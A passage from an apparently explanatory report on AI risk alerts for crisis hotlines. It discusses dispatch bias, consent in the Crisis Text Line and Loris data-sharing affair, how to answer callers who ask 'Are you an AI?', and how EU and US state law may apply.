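There is better evidence that human staff make different decisions for different groups. *Psychiatric diagnoses, somatic disorders, and emergency dispatches* examined 247,340 contacts with the Veterans Crisis Line that researchers could link to recent medical records. The odds of an emergency visit rose with each psychiatric diagnosis. After adjustment for other characteristics, the odds were 1.88 times as high for people with three diagnoses (95% confidence interval 1.81 to 1.95).

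People with several diagnoses may be in more danger, or staff may take the same words more seriously when they come from someone with a long psychiatric history. The data can't separate these explanations. Either way, a model trained on such decisions could apply the pattern to people who have lived with suicidal thoughts for years without acting on them. One such person, interviewed by Leigh and colleagues, said they called hotlines to stop their chronic suicidal thoughts from becoming dangerous.

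Even if error rates were the same for every group, the harm wouldn't be. S., a tall Black man whom New York police had repeatedly stopped and frisked when he was growing up, found their arrival especially frightening. Leigh and colleagues argue that police visits are more dangerous for Black and Brown, LGBTQ+, disabled and poor people. A hotline should therefore compare both how often false alerts occur in each group and what happens after them.

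### Consent, and the Loris affair

A forecaster has to process every message in a chat, including those from people who are in no danger. Most people will have agreed to this, if at all, by continuing the chat after an automatic reply that linked to the terms of service. That kind of consent looked weak when Crisis Text Line's dealings with Loris.ai became public.

Crisis Text Line, a nonprofit, had spun off a for-profit company called Loris to build customer-service software. It gave Loris anonymised data from crisis conversations. It did not sell the data but, as Neville explains, expected a share of Loris's profits to help fund the hotline. Politico reported the arrangement in January 2022. Within days, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US watchdog, wrote that commercial use of such messages "crosses an ethical line", however thoroughly they were anonymised.

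Crisis Text Line defended itself by saying that it had removed identifying details and that everyone who texted had received and consented to its terms. BBC's *Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship* quotes Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford University, who accepted that the consent might be legal but doubted that people in crisis had fully understood it. Silicon Republic added that researchers have sometimes traced anonymised records back to individuals.

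On 31 January 2022, Crisis Text Line ended the arrangement and changed its terms and privacy policy to match. In a statement that a user reposted in *Suicide hotline shares data with for-profit spinoff*, it said that it had asked Loris to delete the data and that Loris had not accessed any since the beginning of 2020. The user objected that Loris would keep the models it had already built. boyd, who had chaired the board for part of this period, wrote that she too would have been outraged if she had not known the inside details. She also said publicly that she had been wrong to agree to the arrangement.

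Live alerts are easier to defend than Loris, because the hotline analyses a person's messages to help that person. That justification is weaker if an outside company keeps the messages or uses them to train other products. Most people probably wouldn't object to a supervisor reading their chat, but that doesn't mean they would accept both the alerts and an outside company's use of their messages.

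The hotline could use its automatic reply to tell people that software checks their messages for signs of danger, and let them refuse. Those who refused would lose whatever protection the alerts gave, and others might leave. In an Australian survey that Neville describes, about half of respondents said they would be less likely to use a crisis service if they knew it relied on automated technology. They may have been imagining a chatbot, though, so the notice should make clear that a human writes the replies.

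### "Are you an AI?"

Some people already suspect that they are talking to software. Shah and colleagues found that people voiced this suspicion in 1,157 of 75,777 conversations on the Indian WhatsApp line, and the share rose from 0.8% in June 2024 to 2.6% in March 2025. Most of the conversations took place before the line introduced its copilot in March 2025, and the researchers report that counsellors had no AI assistance in any of them, so the study does not show how people react to alerts.

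Of those 1,157 people, 250 said they wanted a human and 2 said they wanted an AI. Only 32 mentioned privacy. The common triggers were unanswered questions and repetitive, impersonal or slow replies. An alert could cause any of these by prompting a counsellor to use a stock phrase or by distracting them from the chat.

Counsellors reassured the person in 975 cases, after which 55% became less suspicious and 28% moved on. In the other 182 cases, counsellors steered the conversation back to the person's problem without answering directly, and 52% of people kept pressing, left or became frustrated. The comparison favours a straight answer, but it isn't a fair test because counsellors may have dodged the question more often with people who were already angry, and because a language model assigned all the labels.

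Live alerts would make it harder for counsellors to give a straight answer when someone asks if they are talking to AI. "I assure you, this is not AI" is true if a person writes every word, but it leaves out the software checking the messages. If the person seeking help found out later, the reassurance could look like a trick. A better reply might be "I'm a person and I write my own messages. We also have software that tells us if someone may be in danger."

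After the helpline introduced its copilot, 16% of surveyed counsellors said clients had asked whether they were AI, and Pham and colleagues report that some used the copilot less afterwards. Half of the 20 interviewees also raised confidentiality, but assurances that client data stayed private and didn't train AI eased the worry. Neville contrasts Trans Lifeline, which promises that machine learning doesn't shape its support, with Crisis Text Line, which uses AI for triage and training but has humans handle every conversation. Either policy lets people choose, as long as the hotline states it clearly and its counsellors follow it.

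### What the law requires

Annex III of the European Union's AI Act, which lists high-risk uses of AI, includes systems that evaluate and classify emergency calls, set priorities for sending police, firefighters or medical aid, or triage patients in emergency healthcare. Queue ranking on a crisis line and risk alerts that help a supervisor decide whether to call an ambulance both come close to this description. But the entry doesn't mention crisis lines, so whether it covers these tools depends largely on whether regulators treat a message to a crisis line as an emergency call. A tool that predicts disengagement seems to fall outside the entry, because it doesn't estimate how urgently someone needs help. Software that infers emotions from a caller's voice could come under a separate entry on emotion recognition, which applies to biometric data but not to text.

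Developers of high-risk systems will have to test their accuracy, check the training data for bias and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Organisations that use the systems will have to assign trained staff to oversee them, keep logs, and tell people when a system helps to make decisions about them. A hotline covered by these rules would therefore have to tell the people who contact it about its risk alerts.

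These duties will not apply until 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a law amending the Act, delayed them. The Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It also gives organisations a broader legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, which could help a hotline check its error rates by ethnicity.

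Several US states have restricted AI in therapy, mainly to stop chatbots from acting as therapists. Illinois went further in 2025 with its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which bars licensed professionals from letting AI detect emotions or mental states in therapy. Read literally, the ban could cover a risk alert that only staff see. The Act also requires the client's specific consent, beyond agreement to general terms of use, when AI supports a recorded or transcribed therapy session. Nevada's 2025 law limits mental health providers largely to administrative uses of AI, which probably don't include an alert about a live conversation.

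It is unclear whether either law covers crisis lines. The Illinois restrictions apply to licensed professionals who provide therapy and exempt peer support. Many hotline counsellors are unlicensed volunteers, and a hotline could argue that a single crisis chat isn't therapy. A centre that employs licensed social workers would have more reason to get legal advice before switching on the alerts.
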